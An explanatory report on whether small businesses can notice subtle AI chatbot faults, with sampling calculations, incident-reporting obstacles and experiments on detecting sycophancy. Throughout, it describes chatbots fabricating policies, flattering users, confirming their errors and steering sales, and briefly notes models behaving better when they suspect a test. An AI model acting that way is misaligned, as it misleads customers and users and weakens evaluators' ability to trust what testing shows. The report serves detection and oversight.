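# Can small firms without AI expertise detect subtle misbehaviour in the AI systems they use?

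## What a small firm would have to notice, and how a bad output becomes a report

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence (AI) get it ready-made. For example, a café owner drafts supplier emails in a free chatbot, or a furniture shop pays a monthly fee for an assistant that answers customers on its website. When such a system gives a false or slanted answer, the people closest to it are the staff and customers of a firm where nobody has training in machine learning. Whether they notice matters to the firm because it is responsible for the mistake, and to the company that built the system because it may learn of some faults only after release. Field detection means noticing faults during real use rather than in testing before release.

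The furniture shop is a deployer, meaning that it uses an AI system in its own work or offers one to customers but did not build the model. The provider is the company that developed and supplies the system or model. Both terms come from European law, though Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines them a little differently. Under the Act, a deployer is any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, outside private life, so a sole trader counts. But a provider can also be someone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name, so a shop that commissions a chatbot and gives it the shop's brand might be a provider in law. For the question of who can notice a fault, that shop still belongs with the deployers, because it knows no more about the model than its customers do.

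A small firm is still responsible for what its AI model produces. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for firms whose agents deal with customers or process refunds. The CMA says a firm is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if someone else designed or runs the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

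The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with 0 to 9 employees used at least one AI technology, against 49% of those with 250 or more. But firms with fewer than ten people make up the great majority of British businesses, so most firms that use AI are small. Among businesses using AI, 17% of the smallest described their use as extensive, against 9% of the largest. Estimates of AI use vary a lot with the question asked. The ONS notes that surveys of senior executives put AI use at 71% of UK firms, and 55% of employees say they use AI for work or education, against 35% of businesses with ten or more staff. That last gap probably exists partly because staff use tools their employer never adopted, and a firm cannot check output it does not know about.

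### Three kinds of subtle misbehaviour

Subtle misbehaviour is output that looks acceptable to an ordinary reader but is false, slanted or against the reader's interest. Garbled text and obscene replies do not count, since anyone can spot them. Three kinds matter here, and each requires something rather different from the person who is supposed to notice it.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, means presenting invented facts, sources, quotations or policies as real. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that sale items can be returned within 60 days, when the shop has no such policy. The owner, who wrote the real policy, would spot the error immediately, but the customer has nothing to compare the answer with.

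Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user when the facts do not warrant it. Suppose the same owner pastes in a plan for a second branch that assumes full trade from the first month, and the assistant calls it strong and well thought out. A fact-check may find nothing false in the reply. The owner needs a second opinion, but the praise makes one seem unnecessary. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of its ChatGPT model that went well beyond compliments, also validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

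Manipulative output steers a person's choice by hidden or unfair means, such as concealed advertising or false urgency. Suppose an electrical retailer's sales tool keeps recommending the washing machine with the highest margin, whatever the customer has said about budget. Each recommendation is defensible on its own, so someone would have to compare many of them to notice the slant. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports the CMA's view that an agent which steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests probably breaks the law. The retailer may not know its tool is doing this, and rising sales would give it little reason to check.

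### Who reads the output

Two situations need separating, because the chance of noticing differs so much between them.

Sometimes staff read the output before anyone uses it, as when the café owner reads the email before sending it. This gives someone who knows the business a chance to object. But reading is a weaker safeguard than checking, and a sycophantic output flatters the person reading it.

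In other cases the output goes straight to customers, and the firm never sees it unless someone reads the chat logs. The owner's knowledge of the real refund policy does not help then, because the only reader is a customer who does not know the policy.

No survey counts small firms in each situation. The nearest figure from the ONS is that around 31% of businesses with 0 to 9 employees use AI to provide or personalise products or services. This must be a share of AI users rather than of all firms, because close to 60% report using AI to improve operations and only 28% have adopted it at all. That makes about 9% of all firms of that size (31% of 28%). This is a rough proxy for customer-facing use, because a firm can personalise a product without giving customers a chatbot, and some firms with a chatbot will have reported it under operations.

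### Six filters between a fault and a database

Suppose somebody does notice. For anyone outside the firm to learn of it, several more things have to happen. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set them out as a funnel leading to an incident database, a public collection of records of harm or near-harm involving AI, drawn mostly from news reports. The funnel has six filters:

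1. Detection: the harm occurs, and someone could detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The furniture shop's 60-day return policy can illustrate each of these in turn, alongside a real case from a much larger firm. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother's death. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's website chatbot suggested that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the bereavement fare after travelling.

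The error came to light when airline employees told Moffatt that the retroactive application the chatbot had described did not exist. At the furniture shop, a similar error would surface only if a customer tried to return something. A customer who kept the sofa would never find out, and neither would one whose refund an obliging assistant approved anyway.

Mistakes can be hard to trace to an AI system. When a customer insists on a rule that does not exist, the shop owner will naturally suspect that the customer misread the website or is being dishonest. Moffatt spent two and a half months trying to get a partial refund. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* recounts that in February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation, and the airline then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

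That screenshot also served as the record of the bad output. Few customers asking a shop about a sofa will take one. The shop may have a chat log if its supplier keeps logs and the owner knows where to find them.

A small firm that notices a bad output has very little reason to report it. Refunding the customer and correcting the chatbot settles the matter, while reporting the error draws attention to a possible breach of consumer law. An owner who wanted to report it anyway would struggle to find the right place. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, and found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble working out where to send a report. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymity. Of the four forms run by AI developers, one took safety incidents and three took only vulnerabilities, a computer security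 term that does not obviously cover a chatbot inventing a returns policy. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location. A shop that rents its chatbot from a software company may not know whose model it uses. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a report to the software company may never reach the model's provider.

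Incident databases depend mostly on the press. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database mainly news articles, and the OECD's incident monitor automatically sorts clusters of news stories. Moffatt took his dispute to a tribunal, and reporters wrote about it after the tribunal published its decision in February 2024, fifteen months after the chat. When a shop settles a complaint with a refund at the counter, there is no public record for reporters to find.

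Scope is the easiest of the six for this fault. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms or near-harms to people, property or the environment that implicate an AI system, and a customer's financial loss plausibly qualifies. The praised business plan would be harder to report because there was never a distinct event. If the second branch fails two years later, the causes will include rent, weather and a competitor.

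Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for the filters, but they point out that the biases at the different stages multiply. Purely as an illustration, if half of all cases got through each filter, one in 64 would end up in a database. Real rates surely differ between filters and between kinds of fault, and slow, subtle harm is among the least likely to get through. Even when staff detect a fault, such as an invented policy in a draft, they may simply delete it, and nobody outside the firm hears of it. The absence of small firms from the public record is therefore weak evidence about whether they notice faults, because the record would look much the same whether they caught faults and kept quiet or missed them altogether.

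### Two expectations

People who have thought about field detection expect quite different things from it.

Optimists expect users to find faults that testing missed, because there are many users and they know their own trades. Longpre and colleagues argue similarly that developers and deployers cannot find all the critical flaws in general-purpose systems, especially in settings nobody considered during development, and that outside researchers and users have subject knowledge that the builders lack.

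AI developers have made learning from use part of their case for gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once pictured highly capable AI arriving in a single jump, so that experience with earlier systems would teach little about it. The company now pictures a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers can use what they learn from faults in one system when they build the next, and some of that learning has to come from real use because theory and laboratory work cannot predict every fault. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the policy as "deploying systems iteratively, and learning from their interactions with the world", and added that it is not the company's only safety strategy. The argument requires faults to leave some trace that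 the provider can detect, but no particular firm has to notice them, because the provider also monitors its systems after release.

The best evidence for the hopeful view predates today's chatbots. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which ordinary users exposed a biased or harmful algorithm. Twitter had tested its automatic photo cropping for bias before using it, but users who posted test images and built on each other's results still discovered that it favoured white faces. In an earlier study that the paper cites, a product team spent many months on gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Another case involves small firms directly. A large group of business owners worked together to test whether Yelp's review filter worked against companies that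 did not buy advertising. These efforts required people who knew what the right output looked like and cared about it, but not technical knowledge of the algorithm.

It is doubtful how far this applies to a shop with a chatbot. Shen and colleagues picked cases where users had already spotted something, so the study doesn't measure what share of faults users miss. Those faults were also visible to many people. Anyone could look at a cropped photo, and the Yelp owners could compare their experiences of the same filter. A chatbot's answer about refunds appears in one private conversation, and the next customer may get a different answer.

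Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models' errors are hard to detect because the models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. Sycophancy makes this worse by discouraging users from checking. Expertise is only a partial defence. They cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent cases in it, and they think skilled people are most exposed when they lack the time or resources to evaluate what they read, as is often the case in small firms. The paper does not measure how often people miss errors.

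OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) similarly reported that as ChatGPT became more accurate "its mistakes become more subtle", and that the trainers whose job is to look for those mistakes could find them hard to spot. People reviewing the model's code with help from an AI critic outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but mistakes should keep getting harder to spot as models improve, because developers presumably fix the most obvious errors early.

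The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 offers support for both views. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear, and the company began a full rollback on Monday. Real use had exposed within days what testing had missed. But the small group of ordinary users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. User ratings had probably also helped to cause the fault, since people sometimes give a thumbs-up to the more agreeable answer. And the provider reached its conclusion by looking across a huge number of conversations, while a deployer sees only its own.

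Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate what most firms notice from what the provider learns. Suppose 10,000 small firms use the same chatbot with the same fault, and 1% of them notice and tell the provider. The provider has 100 reports, which is plenty. The other 9,900 firms have noticed nothing, so the sceptics are right about nearly all the firms. The remaining dispute is whether even 1% would notice a given fault. They probably would if the chatbot invented a policy, because sooner or later some customer will try to use it. It is much less clear that they would notice flattery, since the people who receive it may be content. The 100 reports also assume that firms tell the provider what they notice, when they could simply fix the problem themselves and carry on.

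## How many outputs must be checked to find a rare fault

Whether even 1% of firms would notice a fault depends partly on how much output they read. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot has 400 conversations a week, and the owner spends about an hour reading 20 of them. If 1% of the conversations contain a fault, four customers a week get a bad answer. All numbers about the shop are illustrative.

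### The chance of a catch

The base rate, p, is the share of all outputs that are in fact faulty. The recognition rate, r, is the share of faulty outputs that a reader identifies as faulty when looking at them. A conversation picked at random produces a catch only if it is faulty and the owner recognises the fault, and the chance of that is p times r. The chance of no catch is therefore 1 − pr for one conversation, and (1 − pr)^n for n of them if faults occur independently. That makes the chance of at least one catch:

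1 − (1 − pr)^n

Vets have the same problem when a few animals in a herd may be infected. The European *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* for foot-and-mouth disease solves a formula of this form for n to work out how many samples to take.

An owner who recognises every fault has an 18% chance of catching one in a week's reading, and needs about 298 checks, or 15 weeks, for a 95% chance. An owner who recognises only 30% of faults needs about 997 checks, or 50 weeks, for the same chance, and by then about 200 customers will have had a bad answer. But 95% is a demanding standard, and even at 30% recognition the owner has a better than even chance of catching a fault within 12 weeks.

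Checks needed for a 95% chance of one catch, at 20 checks a week (illustrative):

| Base rate | Perfect recognition | 30% recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 (3 weeks) | 198 (10 weeks) |
| 1% | 298 (15 weeks) | 997 (50 weeks) |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 (3 years) | about 10,000 (nearly 10 years) |

A fault rate of 1% looks low for a general chatbot, but it could be about right for an assistant that answers a narrow range of questions about sofas. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). A chart from OpenAI shows at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of real ChatGPT responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5, a 2025 model. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a lower hallucination rate of 1.47% for clinical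 summaries, and points out that errors this rare can go unnoticed in individual outputs but still add up over many of them.

The owner can also shorten the wait by choosing which conversations to read. If all the faults occur in conversations about returns, and those are a fifth of the total, the base rate among them is 5%. Reading only those cuts the wait from 50 weeks to 10. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calls the equivalent for animals risk-based sampling. An owner who reads only conversations about returns will miss any faults in those about delivery.

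### Recognition may fall when faults are rare

The formula treats r as fixed, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from non-targets about as well, but they wanted more evidence before saying that a target was there. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. There were signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than published.

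If the same holds for reading chat logs, a provider that halves the fault rate will cut the number of faults caught by more than half. But these were visual searches, and judging whether a reply is slanted is more like sorting items into categories. Caruso and colleagues cite sorting experiments in which people who got no feedback widened the category to include more items as real examples became rarer. A shop owner gets little feedback, so the result might be more false alarms instead of more misses.

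Two people who each recognise 30% of faults would together catch 51% if their misses were unrelated. In practice they may catch fewer, because people who see the same low base rate in the same setting can make the same mistakes, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). The owner could estimate the shop's recognition rate by having a colleague slip ten bad replies into the reading pile and counting how many the owner catches. Psychologists have also tried planting known targets in visual searches, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, but their aim is to help people miss fewer real targets.

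### What a clean record shows

Suppose the owner reads 300 conversations and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the highest fault rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of checks, which here is 1%. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 5% for p, where p is the fault rate and n is the number of checks. So even if the owner has found no faults in 15 weeks, the chatbot could still be giving four customers a week a bad answer.

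That assumes the owner would have recognised any fault. If the owner would recognise 30% of faults, the limit rises to 3.3%, or 13 customers a week. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises that anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

The rule also assumes that the next conversation will be like the last 300. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) rejects this assumption for legal drafting, because each document is particular and a judgement about one does not carry over to another. This seems right for a contract that a firm drafts once. It is less convincing for a chatbot that answers the same few questions all day, as long as the chatbot itself stays the same, which it may not. Experts at three workshops run by the US standards agency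 NIST included keeping up with vendors' rapid releases among the difficulties of monitoring AI systems (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026). If the supplier changes the model every three months, the owner never reaches 300 checks on one version.

### False alarms and trends

A false alarm is a sound output that a reader wrongly marks as faulty. Suppose the owner raises false alarms on 2% of sound conversations and recognises 30% of faulty ones. Of every 1,000 conversations, 10 are faulty, and the owner flags three of them. The owner also flags about 20 of the 990 sound ones, so only three of the 23 flags, or 13%, are correct. Even if the owner recognised every fault, only about a third of the flags would be correct.

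This hardly matters when the owner suspects the assistant of inventing a returns policy, because they can look up the real one in a minute. But they have nothing to look up if they suspect it was too positive about a business plan. An owner whose suspicions mostly turn out to be unfounded may also stop raising them.

Telling whether the chatbot is getting worse is even harder. Suppose the fault rate doubles from 1% to 2% after an update. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet it, the formula Stevenson gives for comparing two groups requires roughly 2,300 checks before the update and 2,300 after it. At 20 checks a week, each period would take more than two years. This assumes the owner recognises every fault. If the owner recognises only 30% of them, each period requires about 7,800 checks. A small firm reading a sample of its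 chats on its own cannot realistically confirm a change of this size.

### Pooling the reports of many firms

A thousand such shops together read 20,000 conversations a week. About 200 of those are faulty, and owners who recognise 30% of the faulty ones catch 60. If they report 5% of what they catch, the provider gets three true reports a week. A single shop would need about 50 weeks of reading to catch three faults.

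But the owners also have about 400 false alarms a week. If they report 5% of those too, the provider gets 20 false reports along with the three true ones and needs a statistical way to screen them. The reports would be much more useful if owners checked their suspicions before reporting them.

A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries: zero reports mean much more if 99% of residents have answered than if 10% have. If owners reported 5% of the faults they caught, and this produced an average of three true reports a week, only about 5% of weeks would have none. If they reported 0.5% of the same number of faults, about three weeks in four would have none. The provider doesn't know which reporting rate applies.

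Pooling works when the firms use the same model, have the same fault and report to one place. Even AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Firms that use the same model may not have the same fault, because each deployer can add a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a customer's first message. In *FIGS* (2026), an instruction to put accuracy first lowered the sycophancy rate of all eight recent models tested. Faults can also vary with customers' phrasing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

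So an average of 1% across 1,000 shops might be 10% in the 100 shops that share a badly written prompt and zero in the other 900. The provider would still get its three true reports a week. But engineers who tried to reproduce the fault with a different prompt would find nothing, and the 900 unaffected owners could read outputs for years without finding a fault. Counts from clustered cases also carry less information than they seem to. Stevenson corrects for this by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of checks per firm and ρ measures how alike the results within a firm are. With 20 checks per firm and a ρ of 0.05, the 20,000 checks give as much information about the overall rate as about 10,300 independent ones.

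### Two tests that need no expertise

An owner who reads chat logs has to wait for a customer to raise the right subject. The owner could instead question the AI system directly.

An owner can write down 30 questions that customers often ask, with the correct answers, and put them to the chatbot every month. The owner will then recognise nearly every wrong answer by comparing it with the correct one. If the chatbot always wrongly says that customers can return sale items within 60 days, the first check will catch the error. The owner can also easily see when answers change from month to month, because the questions stay the same. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring depends heavily on the particular use, which gives an advantage to an owner who knows what customers ask.

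Faults that come and go are harder to catch this way. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, asking once has a 10% chance of catching the error, and the owner would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found the same problem in safety testing, where estimated failure rates were near zero after a few attempts per prompt and rose with more attempts. The list also misses whatever the owner did not think to include. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models up to a million times on variations of simple maths problems that they almost always get right. One model failed on 0.025% of the variations of one problem, and the failures tended to be concentrated among certain variations, which a short list could easily miss.

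To test for sycophancy on a question of judgement, where there is no known answer to check against, the owner can ask the same question from opposite standpoints. In one conversation, the owner pastes in the plan for a second branch and says, "I'm keen to do this." In a new conversation, with any memory feature off, the owner pastes in the same plan and says, "I'd rather not do this." If the assistant recommends going ahead the first time and holding back the second, it is following the owner's wishes, since the plan has not changed.

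In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models neutral questions about everyday choices, 30 times each, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked those questions again while stating a preference for the opposite verdict. The models reversed their verdicts in 5% to 56% of cases, and the more capable models generally did so less often.

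The reversals were much harder to detect from a single reply. Jiang and colleagues trained software to spot them from the reply alone. When given one sycophantic and one honest reply, the best detector correctly identified which was which about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They had told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed the easiest clues, and they did not test human readers. Still, the result suggests that an owner reading one favourable verdict has little evidence of whether it is sycophantic.

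Asking from both sides also helps avoid mistaking a model's consistent preference for flattery. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a small, older model agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than films, but usually disagreed with users who preferred films, which suggests a preference for books. Its answers about cats and dogs looked more like flattery, because it agreed with everyone, whichever animal they preferred.

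The result depends a lot on how the owner expresses the disagreement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven recent models moral questions, then either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without offering one. The models that changed their answers most under one approach were generally not those that changed them most under the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. The effects were much larger on questions where a model was already undecided, so a borderline plan is a better test than an obviously bad one. Answers can also change by chance, so each version needs several attempts. And when a question has a correct answer, a reversal may be a model correcting its own mistake.

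The opposite-standpoint test can miss flattery that leaves the verdict unchanged. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several such forms, including leaving out an uncomfortable concern and matching the user's level of confidence. An assistant could advise against the second branch both times and never mention that the rent is unaffordable. Someone reading the answers won't reliably notice the omission either, because nothing in them points to it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the policy institute IAPS, reports that recent models also often identify a situation as a possible test, so either test may show better behaviour than customers get.

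A consistent slant can pass both tests. The electrical retailer's sales tool may get every price and specification right and recommend the same high-margin washing machine whether or not the customer likes the brand, which would look like a stable opinion. To expose the slant, the retailer would have to change something that ought to affect the answer, such as the customer's budget, and see whether the recommendation changes.

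## Experiments on noticing flattery and undue agreement

Most people who use a chatbot at work are not looking for flattery, unlike an owner who already suspects it and asks about the second branch from opposite standpoints. A few experiments give some idea of how often people notice flattery when they are not looking for it.

### Two chatbots, one of them a yes-man

The most direct evidence comes from *Invisible Saboteurs*, by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025). They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, and gave them two small programs to repair. One predicted people's incomes and the other predicted wine quality, and each contained four planted errors. Every student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, without being told that the chatbots differed.

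Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4.1. Before either one answered, a separate model that had the solutions gave it a list of any mistaken beliefs in the student's message. The low-sycophancy chatbot received no further instructions and tended to correct the mistakes. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to be sycophantic. In a trial on 80 questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the sycophantic chatbot more validating in 90% of comparisons and the other one more accurate in 68%. On open-ended questions, the judge found no significant difference. The experiment therefore tested agreement with errors, and the researchers deliberately excluded excessive flattery.

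The students wrote down what they thought was wrong with each program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the low-sycophancy chatbot, but only 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with the sycophantic one. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally. But with the sycophantic chatbot they spent 47% of their time acting on bad ideas that it had confirmed, compared with 3% with the other. One student spent several turns trying to get an irrelevant piece of code to run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

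The researchers also had the students rate 12 statements about each program, before and after, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The low-sycophancy chatbot weakened wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one left them roughly unchanged. The sycophantic chatbot also reduced students' well-placed confidence by about 22 points, though by much less among those who used chatbots often. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly.

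Despite this, the students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When interviewers asked them to describe any differences, seven of the 24 mentioned something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering no alternatives. Another five had noticed a difference but attributed it to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The other 12 had noticed nothing. The paper's headline figure of 71% combines these last two groups to give the share who missed the sycophancy. The introduction loosely describes it as the share who detected no differences at all, which was 50%.

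With so few people, the true share who would notice could be between about 15% and 49%. The students also compared two chatbots rather than judging individual replies, so this share is not quite a recognition rate. A firm with one chatbot has nothing to compare it with, which should make noticing harder. The sycophantic chatbot was also probably an exaggerated case. On the other hand, 15 minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and some students who first said they saw no difference named one when pressed.

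Several students blamed themselves for bad results. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. People who blame themselves in this way won't report a fault in the AI, even if they have noticed that something went wrong. When the interviewers raised the subject, half the students also described real chatbots agreeing too readily, so many had heard of the problem and still missed it in the chatbot they were using. Neither frequent chatbot use nor familiarity with machine learning predicted who would notice the sycophancy.

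### Agreement that looks like objectivity

Much larger experiments suggest that people prefer the sycophantic version. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) first compared 11 models with people on more than 11,000 requests. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When Reddit users had agreed that someone was wrong in a personal dispute, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

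The researchers then ran three experiments with American participants. In the first two, 804 and 801 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat. People who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%.

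These participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. Trust was also 6% to 9% higher, and willingness to return 13% higher, where the researchers compared them. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If so, a shop owner looking for bias may well suspect a disagreeable assistant rather than a sycophantic one.

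Some of this preference may be a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The ratings also don't directly measure whether participants noticed flattery, since someone could notice it and still enjoy it.

### Open praise and silent agreement

People do sometimes become suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with them, and praise seems to put them off. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. Adopting the participant's opinion lowered the chatbot's authenticity rating from 4.03 to 3.55 out of 7 when it paid compliments, but raised the rating from 3.71 to 4.09 when its tone was neutral.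 Trust followed the same pattern.

Participants were much worse at identifying what the chatbot was doing. When asked whether it had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, they rated the chatbot that did so 4.58 out of 7 and the one that did not 4.01. Their ratings for warmth and compliments differed even less, at 4.97 and 4.81. Some people may have vaguely sensed insincerity without being able to name the cause, and a fault report based on that feeling would not be very helpful.

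Recognition is much better when people read someone else's conversation and know what to look for. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) showed people conversations in which a chatbot either flattered and agreed with a user or challenged them. The readers then rated the chatbot on questions such as whether it had disagreed with the user's points. In the first study, with 291 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy and the challenging one scored 2.70. A random reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In the second study, the figure was about 87%.

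The scale has three parts, and they relate to trust quite differently. These are the results of the first study:

| Part of the scale | Sycophantic chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery | 3.82 | 2.17 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | +0.24 |

Readers could clearly see uncritical agreement when a question directed them to it, but only fawning made them trust the chatbot less. These conversations were about personal and moral matters, where a reader can see that a chatbot never objects. To spot agreement with a factual error, the reader also has to know that it is an error.

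*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an older experiment with 100 people, did find that trust fell after a model agreed with users on false claims. These users relied on the model only 58% of the time.

Sycophancy is hardest to notice when it involves no praise or false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) adapted a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone might guess "increases by 2", and a chatbot could then offer 8-10-12 as another example. That example is correct, but it fits the wrong guess just as well as it fits the actual rule.

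The authors show mathematically why this would mislead even a perfectly rational person. Call the person's current guess h\*. An impartial helper draws its examples from the real process, and with enough of them the person will settle on the true rule, provided it is among the rules they are considering. A sycophantic helper instead draws examples from p(d | h\*), meaning the examples one would expect if the guess were right. The person doesn't know this and updates in the normal way, multiplying the prior probability of each rule by how well the rule predicts the new example:

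p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

Repeated examples chosen to suit h\* will make the person more and more confident in it. But averaged over many people, the share who favour each rule stays the same as after the first clue, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

In an experiment with 557 people, 29.5% of those who saw random correct examples found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no instruction to be agreeable. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as a model explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating, which may have raised its success rate, but probably not fivefold. GPT-5.1 may have chosen matching examples out of habit rather than sycophancy, but the effect on the user is the same.

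A business plan can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the furniture shop's owner asks what supports opening a second branch, and the assistant lists five true facts in its favour. The owner could check each fact and find no error, and there may be no compliment to arouse suspicion. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people more certain and more extreme in their views, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. So the validation people are most likely to notice may change their minds less than the one-sided choice of facts.

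### Knowing about flattery offers little protection

A chatbot may still influence a user who knows that it flatters. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. But it did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment could have missed a very small benefit.

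When Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from either a person or an AI, participants trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. A small firm that warns its staff about sycophancy may therefore make them more sceptical without improving their decisions. The warning could still help if it prompts them to do something specific, such as asking the question again from the opposite standpoint.

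### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

Many of these experiments used GPT-4o or other older models. Newer models do better on some tests, but the improvement depends heavily on how the user phrases the question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 decisions, each with two defensible options, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. Each model answered only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options so that the model's own preference would cancel out.

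When asked neutrally whether an option was the better choice, the models said yes 48% of the time on average. Adding a confident "right?" lowered this to 41%, while a tentative "maybe?" raised it to 68%. In most model families, newer releases resisted "right?" more than older ones. But when the user said they had already settled on the option before asking, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, one recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after the user announced a decision.

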